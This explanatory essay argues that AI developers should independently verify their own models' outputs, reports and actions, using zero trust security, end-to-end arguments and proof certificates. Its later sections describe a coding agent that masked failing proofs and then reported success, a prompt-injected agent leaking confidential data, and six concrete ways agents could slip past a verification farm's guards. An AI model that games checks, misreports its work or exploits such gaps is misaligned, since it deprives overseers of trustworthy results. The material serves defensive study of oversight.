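# Should AI developers independently check the work of models running inside their own systems?

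## Zero trust: why computer security stopped trusting by network location

Zero trust is the computer security principle that an organisation should not grant a request for data or services merely because it comes from inside its own network or from a machine it owns. It replaced an older arrangement in which security staff guarded the edge of the network and mostly trusted whatever was inside. AI developers, meaning the organisations that build AI systems and run them on their own infrastructure, now have models inside their networks that write code, report on their own work and operate other software. A developer may feel entitled to trust such a model because it built the model and keeps it on its own machines, much as security engineers once felt entitled to trust the computers in their offices.

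### The perimeter and its weakness

A perimeter is the boundary around the networks, accounts and machines that an organisation controls. In the traditional design, a firewall at this boundary filters traffic between networks. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes how this worked for staff. Employees on the right network in the office reached internal services directly. Those at home or in a coffee shop first connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that in effect places a distant computer behind the firewall. In both cases, connecting to the privileged network gave them access. This kind of trust is implicit because it is based on where something is or who owns it, without evidence about the particular request.

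*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, cites a motto of the security profession that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft in the middle. Many internal systems had passwords of their own, but an attacker who got through the shell still had what *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) calls "relatively easy access" to the systems inside. Firewalls at the edge of a network block attacks from the internet but do much less to stop an attacker who is already inside. Intruders commonly took over one poorly defended machine and used its connections and stored passwords to reach the next, which is called lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security guidance for federal agencies, lists lateral movement among the biggest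 challenges those agencies have faced.

Some attackers already had access and didn't need to break in. Kindervag's main case is Philip Cummings, who had clients' passwords because he worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for the ring kept downloading reports until 2002. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. Neither the employer nor the credit bureaus noticed; a customer, Ford Motor Credit, worked it out from its bills and consumers' complaints. Part of the fault was neglect, since the access codes evidently still worked long after Cummings had left. But in those two years, apparently nobody checked the downloads for anything beyond a valid code.

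### One request under both models

Under the perimeter model, when an employee in an office requests payroll records from a laptop, the request travels over the office network straight to the payroll server. The server may require a password, but the firewall only checks traffic that crosses the network's boundary, and this request stays inside. Nobody has confirmed that the laptop is free of malicious software or that the person using it is the employee, and an intruder working through an infected laptop on the same desk would get the same records.

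Under zero trust the request has to pass two components. A *policy decision point* works out whether to allow it, and a *policy enforcement point* opens or blocks the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues split the decision point further, into a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out. In one arrangement they describe, the steps run as follows:

1. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
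2. The policy engine weighs what the organisation knows about the employee's role and privileges, the laptop's software and missing security updates, the minimum requirements for payroll data, and current threats.
3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the payroll database. The gateway and the software on the laptop together make up the enforcement point.
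4. The connection closes when the work is finished, or earlier if the policy administrator ends it, for instance because the employee fails to prove their identity again.

Sitting in the office has gained the employee very little.

A device's access can also change from one day to the next. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system at Google that sorts devices into tiers of trust and assigns every resource a minimum tier. A company laptop that has been offline for a while and lacks some minor updates drops to a middle tier and loses access to certain applications. One that lacks a critical update may reach only the services that repair it, and one known to be stolen can reach nothing.

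Access decisions can also take past behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues imagine a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The officer's role permits each request, so a policy engine that evaluates requests individually may miss the change, while one that keeps a history can raise an alarm.

### From the Jericho Forum to NIST

The idea of zero trust is older than the name. In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that the network boundary was dissolving, which they called de-perimeterisation. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, the industry consortium that housed the forum, announced that the forum would close because de-perimeterisation had become an established "fact". The forum was judging its own success, though, and an industry can accept that the boundary is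 dissolving well before it changes its defences.

Kindervag supplied the term "zero trust" in 2010 and criticised the slogan "trust but verify". He wrote that security professionals "trust a lot but verify very little", because trusting is the default and verifying is hard. He wanted organisations to secure every access regardless of location, restrict users to what their jobs require, and inspect and log all traffic. He also thought it a mistake to speak of trusting network traffic at all, because the stated sender of a data packet may be forged and the packet contains nothing about the sender's intentions. His evidence consists of criminal cases and a list of breaches by insiders, which show that insiders abuse trust but not how many such crimes the new model would have stopped.

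Google became the best-known early adopter. In December 2009 it detected an intrusion into its corporate systems, later known as Operation Aurora. Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. An undated web page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, traces the company's zero trust programme, BeyondCorp, to this attack. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described Aurora as a story about "how we got it wrong".

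Tishbi and colleagues, writing from inside Google, date the rethink to 2011 and attribute it to more ordinary causes, without mentioning the attack. Staff increasingly worked outside the office, and contractors inside it needed only some of the company's resources. Corporate services were moving to outside cloud providers, and vulnerable or compromised laptops regularly came inside the perimeter. The two accounts are compatible, but the second is arguably more informative because it implies that the perimeter would have stopped working even without a major attack. Ward and Beyer announced that Google was abolishing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the internet, where every user would have to pass the same controls.

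NIST published general guidance on zero trust in August 2020. A practical follow-up, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), documents 19 example systems built with 24 collaborators. Many organisations still run zero trust alongside an old network perimeter.

### What NIST asks for, and what it leaves trusted

NIST defines zero trust as a collection of concepts meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each requester only the access the task needs, such as permission to read payroll records but not to change them. Treating the network as compromised means designing as though an attacker were present, whether or not anyone has found one. The definition uses "minimize" because, as Rose and colleagues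 concede, nobody can eliminate the uncertainty.

NIST sets out seven tenets of zero trust, and the most important here concerns location and ownership. A request from the organisation's own network must meet the same security requirements as one from anywhere else. NIST rules out trust based *solely* on location or ownership, but both may still serve as evidence. The policy engine must evaluate every request, but it may reasonably place more confidence in a company laptop with a company-issued certificate than in an unknown machine sending the same request.

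The tenets also require the organisation to grant access session by session, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. This guidance is also milder than its reputation, because the evaluation behind a session need only have happened "sometime recently". To compensate, the organisation monitors its machines continuously and can require users to authenticate again mid-session, for instance when they ask for something new or behave oddly. Google's rule, as Tishbi and colleagues state it, is stricter and applies to every request. Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach.

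Even an organisation that fully adopted zero trust would still have to trust a good deal. A check's *trusted base* is everything people must rely on, unchecked, for the check to mean anything. In NIST's design, the policy engine and policy administrator are at the centre of that base, and no resource can communicate with another without their approval. A member of staff who can edit the engine's rules can make a mistake or an unapproved change, and an attacker who subverts the policy administrator can let in any device they like. NIST therefore calls for every change to these components to be logged and audited, so that trust is concentrated in a few closely monitored places. The engine also depends on accurate device records. Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors, transposed identifiers and parts swapped during repairs could corrupt these records, and that a wrong record could make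 a legitimate device lose access.

NIST calls the space behind each enforcement point an *implicit trust zone*. Rose and colleagues compare it to the area past an airport security checkpoint, where passengers mix with crew and staff near the gates. Everyone there counts as trusted, because the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it. An organisation that puts one gateway in front of a whole data centre creates a large trust zone. Moving the gateway to the payroll database shrinks the zone to that database, but some zone always remains.

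Zero trust also does little about a person who is entitled to access. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and laptop may still be able to open the employee database. A dishonest officer can open it too. Kindervag describes Cynthia Whitehead, who had access to her employer's payroll as part of her job. She reactivated the records of more than a dozen former employees, listed them as currently working, and collected about $300,000 in their wages over three years. Under zero trust, she would have had the right role and, presumably, a laptop that met the security requirements. An alarm triggered by someone opening 100 records in a day would probably have missed a dozen false entries spread over years. Catching them required someone to compare the payroll with the people actually at work. Unlike access control, that would have been an independent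 check, one that tests a result without relying on the word of whoever produced it.

### What "inside the perimeter" means for an AI system

The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn their abilities from large amounts of text and other data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a model is inside its developer's perimeter. The developer trained it, owns it and hosts it, so its requests start from machines on the developer's own network. When the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps, the developer also gives it credentials, such as an account on the code repository or a key to a database. To other systems on the network, its requests then look like those from a member of staff or an approved program.

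A perimeter model would treat all of this as grounds for trust. Under NIST's tenets, the developer can count it as evidence but can't rely on it alone. NIST's definition of the "subjects" that request access is already broad enough to cover a model, since it includes applications and other non-human entities. Rose and colleagues briefly discuss software agents that manage network security, and in 2020 they called the question of how these agents should prove their identity "an open issue". An agent might need only an API key, a string of characters that identifies a program, while a human administrator would also need a second proof of identity. Rose and colleagues also warned that an attacker able to interact with an agent might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do. The warning was about security tools, but it also fits a language model that reads incoming email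 and holds a key to the payroll database, since an outsider might influence the model by sending it a message, without stealing a password.

Such a model produces outputs, self-reports and actions. Suppose a developer asks its own model to correct an error in the payroll program. The corrected code is an *output*, the work the model delivers. The model also writes a message saying that it ran the full set of tests and that all of them passed. This message is a *self-report*, a statement by the model about its own work, beliefs or reasons. The model then runs a command that installs the new code on the live payroll server. This is an *action*, a step that changes something outside the model's own text.

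The code, the message and the command can each be wrong while the others are fine. The code may be correct even if the model never ran the tests. The tests may have passed, but the command may still install the code on the wrong server. The developer can take time to examine the code itself, but checking the message requires a record of what the model did. The command leaves the least time for checking, because the month's wages may go out before anyone looks into it.

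## Whether the argument extends from network access to model outputs

Zero trust is a rule about requests, and a program or a proof is not a request. Whether the rule has any bearing on a model's work depends on the reasoning behind it. NIST does not set that reasoning out as a formal argument, but a fair reconstruction from Rose and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Some requests from inside the perimeter are legitimate and others are not.
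2. Both kinds come from the same network, and often from the same machines, so an organisation cannot separate them by location or ownership.
3. Granting an illegitimate request can do serious harm.
4. The organisation can get better evidence about each request at a cost it can bear.
5. It should therefore examine that evidence before granting a request, wherever the request comes from.

Applied to model outputs, the argument is about whether an output is correct rather than whether a request is legitimate. The claims about location still hold, since models produce both right and wrong work on the same machines. The claims about harm and the effort of checking are less certain. An intruder who gets one request through may go on to take over other machines, and a computer can check a credential in a fraction of a second. A wrong output might be anything from a clumsy chart title to a payroll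 program that underpays the whole staff, and checking it might take a few seconds or as long as the work itself.

Only part of the argument applies to every model output. A developer should never accept an output merely because it came from a model running inside its own systems. Whether the developer should also check the output depends on how much harm a bad output could do and how many resources the check would take, which both vary by task.

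### What location reveals about an output

Suppose a developer's model writes 1,000 changes to the company's software, and 50 of them are wrong. The model runs on the developer's own machines, so all 50 wrong changes come from inside the perimeter, and so do all 950 correct ones. In the notation of probability, P(inside | wrong) and P(inside | correct) both equal 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

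P(wrong | inside) = P(inside | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(inside) = 1 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05

The chance that a given change is wrong was 5% before the developer considered its location, and it is still 5% afterwards.

In an invented example, a set of automated tests passes 98% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones. If 950 changes are correct and 50 are wrong, about 931 correct changes and 10 wrong ones would pass, so only about 1% of the changes that passed would be wrong. The tests help because wrong changes pass them less often than correct ones do, and a check without that property is useless, however elaborate it is.

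In network security, a request from inside the office was somewhat more likely to be genuine, because attackers were more likely than employees to be outside. The mistake was to treat this weak evidence as proof. When one model's outputs are all produced on its developer's machines, location provides no evidence about which of them to trust, because it is the same for all of them.

### Training and testing as grounds for trust

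A developer could reply that "inside" refers to a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made, as well as its network address. The developer trained the model and tested it on thousands of tasks. It also controls the machines the model runs on, so it can be fairly sure that nobody has swapped the model for another. This is the best objection to the argument, and it is partly right. A developer has good reason to rely more on a model that errs on 2% of test tasks than on one that errs on 20%.

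But the tests give a single value of P(wrong) for all outputs of the kind tested. A developer who knows that 2% of the changes are wrong still doesn't know which ones. More elaborate proof of provenance has the same limit. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with an approved configuration, so that other organisations can tell what they are dealing with. Even if this worked perfectly, an approved agent would pass the comparison whether its answer was right or wrong.

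A model's average reliability may also not apply to the task at hand. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. A model that did well on small repairs may do worse on a payroll program full of old tax rules.

The worked example also shows how a developer could misread a model's results. In the experiment, GPT-4, which is now well out of date, had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40 problems out of 100. A separate program then checked the plans and returned the errors for revision, and by the end 88 plans were valid. That result came from the model and the checker working together. A developer who credited it to the model alone, and so removed the checker as unnecessary, would be back to 40 valid plans.

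High average accuracy also falls when one agent's work feeds into another's. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, a conceptual paper about AI agents that delegate tasks to each other, Mittal (2026) calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, gives a correct final answer only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The calculation assumes that the agents err independently and that no agent repairs an earlier one's mistake, so real chains may do better or worse. Mittal also warns of drift, a change in an agent's reliability after someone updates the model behind it. A developer has an advantage over outside customers because it knows when it has updated its own model, but its old test results still describe the old version.

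A model's provenance is most useful for deciding how much of its work to check. Samani and Atkeson describe how a system can check a model's contributions more or less often depending on how earlier ones turned out. A developer whose model has strong, recent results on a kind of task can reasonably check less of that work. But those results come from measurement, and the developer could have measured someone else's model in the same way.

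### An authorised agent can still be wrong

Another objection is that zero trust does not address whether a statement is correct. Rose and colleagues write that it applies to two areas, authentication (is the requester who it claims to be?) and authorisation (may it do this?). *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that an organisation may hold about an agent: who it is, whose authority it has, whether its request complies with policy, what it did, and what the records show afterwards. A developer could hold all of this evidence about the model that corrected the payroll program and still not know whether the new code calculates the right wage.

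The objection describes zero trust accurately, and installing a policy engine will not make code correct. The reasoning about evidence still applies to model outputs, but it needs the further premise that the model's errors are frequent and serious enough to make checking worthwhile.

Zero trust starts by assuming an attacker is inside the network, so security engineers seldom have to defend that assumption. A developer can't sensibly assume that every model output is wrong, since it would then have no reason to run the model. Instead, the developer has to measure how often the model errs on a given kind of task and estimate how much harm an undetected error would do.

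### Checking at the point of use

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which predates zero trust, sets out the end-to-end argument about where such a check belongs. In its example, a program copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, the software may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, and either computer may crash. Engineers could reinforce every stage and still not be certain of the result. It is better to store the file with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. Once the copy is on B's disk, B reads it back, recalculates the number and sends it to A for comparison. If the numbers differ, the program tries again. This comparison catches damage from any of the stages. The network could not do this alone, because some of the damage happens outside it.

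A network at M.I.T. checked each packet of data on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined one local network to another. Programmers who knew this assumed that their files were safe. But the data had no protection while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, this corrupted some of the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

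Identity checks on an AI agent resemble the tests between gateways. They can confirm that the right model received the right task over a secure connection, but they don't detect errors that arise inside the model. For the payroll program, an end-to-end check would mean running the new code on last month's records before it goes live and comparing the results with the wages staff were owed. Mittal similarly applies the end-to-end argument to networks of agents, to show the limits of what any layer of trust between them can guarantee.

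Saltzer and colleagues still saw value in making the earlier stages reliable. On a network that loses one message in a hundred, a long file would rarely arrive complete, and the program would have to keep starting again. A better network reduces the number of retries, though the program still has to make the final comparison. Similarly, a better model reduces the amount of work that is rejected.

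Confirmation that a message has arrived is also of limited use. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed each delivery, but programs needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message. Saltzer and colleagues wanted the receiving program itself to reply "I did it". A language model can write that sentence without having done the work, so a developer also needs evidence that the reply is true.

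File transfer is an easy case, however. The copy should match the original file, and comparing the two takes little computation and is almost exact. Most outputs have no original to match, so the developer first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what a result must satisfy. For a research plan or a market analysis, a specification may be impossible to write.

How strict the check should be also depends on how people will use the result. Saltzer and colleagues note that a listener who misses a word can ask for it again on a telephone call but not when playing a recorded message. Similarly, a programmer discussing a draft with a model can ask about a doubtful line, but nobody reviews code that is installed automatically overnight.

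### Who checks the checker?

If a developer shouldn't trust its model without checking, it presumably shouldn't trust the checker without checking either, or whatever checks the checker. This objection succeeds against a literal reading of "zero trust," since even NIST's design has a trusted base. But a developer can keep that base small and state what is in it.

Independent checking is often possible because checking an output can be much simpler than producing it. For example, a program that compares wages with contracts is far smaller and easier to inspect than the model that wrote the payroll code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) extends the zero trust principle from networks to the work of AI agents. It gives each verified result a "trust manifest", a list of everything the result still depends on, with a reason for each entry. The entries include the software that reads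 the input files and the human review of the specifications. The list shows anyone who doubts a result where to look, but even a short list can contain a serious error. Philipp concedes that the safeguards could protect a wrong specification just as they protect a right one.

Mittal faces the same objection over outside organisations that test agents and sign a statement of the results. If customers can't trust the agents, why should they trust the testers? Mittal answers that testers should publish enough for others to repeat the test, and that customers will in time compare the testers' predictions with results they observe themselves, which ends the chain of checkers.

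Mittal accepts, however, that when nobody can easily repeat a test, customers must again take the tester's word. Long-range forecasts and strategic advice are probably the clearest cases. A second model or a human expert can review them, but may have no better basis for an opinion than the first model had. The objection still largely holds here, and a developer should treat a favourable review as weak evidence.

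### The comparison with colleagues

Firms routinely check the work of good colleagues, so it need not be excessive to keep checking a model that works well. Programmers review one another's code before it goes live, and banks, as Saltzer and colleagues mention, audit their accounts as a matter of policy and law. An audit can find a withdrawal from the wrong account whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake, and the auditor doesn't have to suspect the clerk of anything.

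Firms also give experienced staff more freedom, and some guidance extends this to AI. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, treats agents as "digital employees" who rise from Intern to Principal. A Junior agent needs human approval for every action. After four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations, it can become a Senior agent, which acts and then notifies people. Promotion to Principal requires accuracy above 99%.

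These thresholds are averages, and an agent that is right 99% of the time still gets 100 actions wrong in 10,000. The acceptance rate is also a doubtful measure, because tired reviewers who approved everything would speed up the agent's promotion. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue among the risks at the Junior level.

An agent may also fail to refer decisions outside its task to someone else, as firms depend on unsupervised staff to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a worker processing invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. A human employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone else. Conventional software stops because no rule covers the case. An agent may infer that renewal would help with the invoices and try to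 pay. Some employees would get it wrong too, but a developer may be running many copies of the same model, and all of them could make the same misjudgement on the same day.

### Mistakes, hijacking and other aims

The check a developer needs depends on what might have gone wrong. The payroll model may misread a tax rule, follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a file, or pursue a goal other than writing a correct program, such as getting all the tests to pass.

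*Mistakes* require testing the output against its specification. The model is not working against the test, so a random sample of its outputs gives a fair estimate of its error rate. But mistaken work can look exactly like good work. Mittal uses "confident-wrong" to describe a fluent, well-formed answer that is incorrect and shows no sign of doubt. People notice a crash at once, but they discover this kind of error only by testing the answer or suffering the consequences.

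*Hijacking* calls for a check on what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could be hijacked on a supercomputer shared by research groups. A group authorises an agent to process genetic data, and an attacker plants an instruction in the data (prompt injection). The agent follows the instruction and sends confidential data out over its usual encrypted connection to the language model. Access controls don't stop this, because the agent's credentials are valid, it has permission to read the files, and the network allows the connection. A test of the output might also find nothing, because the genetic analysis could be perfectly sound. The developer has to compare the agent's behaviour, such as which files it opens and where it sends data, with what the task requires. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation.

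*Other aims* require a check that the model can't tamper with. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that, when its proofs were failing, added an assumption that silenced the failures and then reported success. This can happen without any outsider's involvement, because a developer that rewards a model for passing a check also rewards any shortcut to passing it. The specification and the tests must therefore be out of the model's reach, and something other than the model must run the tests. Checking only a sample of outputs is also less safe here than for honest mistakes, because a model that could tell which outputs the developer would examine might be careful only with those.

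A developer that finds wrong wages in a trial run can reject the code without knowing which of these causes is to blame, but it does need to find out afterwards. If the model made a mistake, correcting the code and adding a test may be enough. If the model was hijacked, the developer has to search for the planted text and for any data that has left the network. If the model tampered with its tests, the developer has to doubt everything else that passed them.

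### What the published guidance covers

Several organisations have published guidance on zero trust for AI agents, most of it about identity and permissions. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) is especially relevant because Anthropic is itself a developer, of the Claude models. The guide is for organisations that deploy agents. The threats it lists include prompt injection, tampered tools, abuse of privileges and attacks through suppliers. Its eight phases of work cover areas such as identity, access, sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment) and controls on inputs and outputs. Anthropic warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

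The output controls have a different purpose from the check that access control lacks. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by Pomerium, which sells access-control products, the guide's output filtering is meant to prevent data loss, and people must approve high-risk actions. A filter of this kind might stop the payroll agent from emailing staff bank details to a stranger, but it would let through a program that paid everyone too little.

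OpenAI goes further on actions, recommending an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It also wants limits that hold even when the agent is mistaken, manipulated or misaligned (pursuing something other than what people intended). In its main coding example, an agent may propose a repair to a program but may not merge it into the main code, so a harmful repair would remain only a proposal. OpenAI adds little about how to establish that the repair works.

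*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise proposes moving from controlling access to controlling actions, by deciding whether to allow, review or deny each of an agent's tool calls. The Cloud Security Alliance does ask for validation of outputs, but only to check that they have the expected structure and comply with content policies, so an incorrect wage in the expected format would pass.

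An ordinary explanation for this gap is that the guides are mostly for security teams, whose job is to keep attackers out and confidential data in. In most firms somebody else is responsible for whether the payroll is right, but this division of labour works only if somebody is responsible for accuracy.

One exception is *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that combine several language models. It treats every output as potentially malicious and calls for formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the output meets its specification. This applies zero trust directly to outputs, but most prose cannot be verified this way because it has no formal specification. Most of the mechanisms the survey covers identify models, control their access or maintain the system around them.

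## Checking the work itself: proofs, code and research results

Formal verification is the most conclusive check on a model's work, and where it applies it can also take little compute. A small program can confirm a proof, or certain logical answers, without anyone having to judge the model that produced them. Ordinary code rarely comes with a proof, so programmers test it, but tests cover only some of what it does. Experts have to read theorems argued in ordinary prose, and laboratories have to test new proteins. A developer should use the strongest check that the output allows and know what it doesn't cover.

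### Certificates: how to check that no solution exists

Many security questions are about whether a solution exists. An engineer might use a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical problems, to find out whether any sequence of steps would let an attacker reach the payroll database. If the solver finds a route, it can print the steps, and anyone can follow them to confirm that they work. If it prints "unsatisfiable", meaning that no route exists, the engineer has nothing to check, and a faulty solver that missed a route would print the same word. Philipp points out that "optimal" has the same problem, because it means that no better solution exists.

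A certificate fixes this. It is a record of the reasoning behind the answer, in steps so small that a simple program can check each of them. Philipp's example has two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions, or clauses:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y satisfies all four. The certificate shows this by adding two steps, each with a hint that lists the earlier lines it uses:

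5. x is true (hint: 1, 2). Suppose x were false. Clause 1 would then make y true, and clause 2 would fail.
6. Contradiction (hint: 5, 3, 4). Step 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

A person could check two statements by trying all four combinations, but 300 statements have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far too many to try. The solver has to search for a refutation, which can be very hard, while the checker only follows the hints. Certificates can be long (the largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes), but that doesn't make any single step harder to check.

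A correct checker won't accept a bad step, so it rejects damaged or forged certificates. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, not the solver or an AI agent that modified it. The checker is small enough for a mathematical proof of its correctness to be practical.

### A verification farm that trusts none of its agents

Philipp's "verification farm" uses AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, to build such checkers. The agents write all the code and proofs, which no human reviews. A human decides what to build and reads the specifications. The design assumes that any agent may make mistakes or cheat, for instance by weakening a specification until it is trivial, editing a test, or exploiting a bug in a checker.

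A checker goes through the following steps:

1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing proofs and checking them by computer. For the certificate above, the specification requires that whenever the checker accepts, the clauses really have no solution.
2. The human reads the specification to see whether it expresses what was intended, and reviewing agents look for counterexamples. The farm then freezes it. An implementing agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the conflict, with evidence, but the software environment refuses its edits.
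3. Agents prove that a set of checking rules meets the specification, and Isabelle generates a working program from those rules. This is the reference checker.
4. Separate agents write a faster checker in the programming language Rust. They prove it correct with a different tool, Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
5. Another agent repeats every test and proof from a clean copy of the files. It rebuilds the programs, compares them bit for bit with the originals, and often writes a new counterexample. Evidence that an agent produces about its own work does not count.
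6. A tool compares the code with its trust manifest, the list of what remains trusted, and fails if the code contains an unlisted shortcut.

Most certificate formats have two checkers, so an error in one tends to show up as a disagreement between them. Only the format for computer arithmetic has a single checker.

Verus relies on a solver called z3, so the fast checkers initially depended on the kind of program they were meant to replace as a source of trust. The agents modified z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and the farm's checkers now examine all of those certificates. They also check the last stage of Verus's translation from program to solver query, since a correct answer to a mistranslated query would not show that the program is correct. The earlier stages of the translation still have to be trusted.

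All 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages passed. The farm also covers answer-set programming, a way of writing planning and configuration problems as rules. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 answer-set solver runs that produced them. The packages were examples from Philipp and the agents, plus the farm's own checkers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of other people's code the farm could handle. The farm reports "not certified" for anything it does not support, which means the result may be right or wrong.

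Checking was fast once the checkers existed. The 3,726 queries took about 22 minutes on one laptop, close to the 23 minutes Verus originally needed to verify the same packages. The fast checker for certificates like the one above was as fast as the best unverified checker. Philipp does not report the cost of the agents' work in building the farm, and did not try to limit it. The human had to review about 5,000 lines of specifications and copies, compared with the roughly 132,000 lines that the agents wrote in Isabelle and Rust.

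### Defects in established tools

The project found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, some of them widely used. The checker drat-trim read the number 010 as 8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as a sign of base-eight notation. It therefore concluded that "statement 8 is true" and "statement 010 is false" contradicted each other, although the second is about statement 10. A companion program, lrat-check, accepted a proof that stated only the contradiction, with no reasoning behind it.

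Four of the solvers answered "unsatisfiable" to problems that had solutions. The fifth, Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem because it ignored commands that withdraw a condition. When a file set x to 1, withdrew that condition and then set x to 2, Sundance proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's checker accepted the proof because it contained no errors. To catch this kind of mistake, a checker must read the original problem directly and confirm that the proof is about it.

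### Six leaks around the checkers

Philipp also tried to make the farm pass false results. The plan was to use autonomous attacking agents, but the agents' safety guardrails refused or halted it, so the tests used a fixed catalogue of planted defects. The verified checkers rejected all five forged certificates, and the translation check rejected all 39 tampered translations. The ordinary software around them did worse, with six gaps:

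- The guard on frozen specifications blocked the file-editing tools but not shell commands, so an agent could still change a specification from the command line.
- The tool that searches for forbidden assumptions skipped some types of file.
- The same tool read one line at a time and missed a forbidden instruction split across two lines.
- Nothing rejected empty tests. All seven of the planted ones passed, including a test that compared a file with itself.
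- The translation check worked, but nothing forced anyone to run it, and one of the three fast checkers had not gone through it.
- A modified checker could reject a proof and still print "VERIFIED", because the proof of its correctness did not cover the code that printed the verdict.

Philipp closed all six, and every planted defect was stopped when the tests were repeated. The tests covered only these attacks, so a new variant might still get through. The guards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded way to write files could change both a specification and the record meant to protect it.

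The mathematics was sound, but the scripts around it had flaws. Outsiders judging a similar system would probably find more problems by asking who can edit the specification, whether the checks must run, and which code prints the result than by concentrating on the proofs because they look difficult.

The agents' own tests gave little warning of problems. One specification, which described how Verus translates programs, went through six independent reviews and failed four. In every round, the program based on it had reported complete success. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a file that two components read differently, and the farm certified a false result.

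### A frozen specification can still be wrong

Freezing a specification also preserves any mistake in it. Philipp's specification for certificate checkers requires every accepted proof to be sound but does not require the checker to accept every sound proof. A checker would therefore meet the specification even if a hidden trigger made it reject sound proofs, or if it secretly copied its input to somebody else. These backdoors are inferred from what the specification leaves out, and Philipp did not build them.

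Published standards contain errors too. In SMT-LIB, the common language for a large class of solvers, one definition had a misplaced parenthesis. Another passage, read literally, gave different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. A team that copied the standard faithfully would have built the errors into its specification and then proved that its software met that specification.

In the payroll example, suppose the specification counts overtime from the fortieth hour, while the staff contracts count it from the thirty-eighth. A verified program would then underpay people every month, despite a proof that it worked as specified. No further proof would reveal this, because the mistake is in the specification itself. Somebody who knows the contracts has to read the specification, and it helps to work through concrete cases, such as what a person who worked 39 hours should receive. Philipp's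 project did something similar by computer. It used the specification to calculate the answers to 615 small programs, and all of them matched an existing solver's answers. That doesn't prove the specification is right, but the test would have exposed many possible errors.

### Lean proofs that outsiders can rerun

Lean is another language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. To find out whether a theorem holds, an outsider can run the kernel and read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. The outsider does not have to follow the proof, which may be thousands of lines long, or know whether a person or a model found it.

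Philipp describes an example from 2026, in which Ho and colleagues verified cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library. AI agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so users have a reason to rely on the code even if they trust neither the agents nor whoever ran them. However, two of the proof methods relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The compiler is larger and more complicated than the kernel, and an error in it could in principle let a false theorem through.

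A Lean proof is most valuable when the statement is much easier to understand than the proof. This is often true in mathematics but less often in software, where an exact statement of what a program should do can be nearly as long as the program. Most code has no such statement, so the developer has to fall back on running it to see what happens.

### Comparing new code with a program that already works

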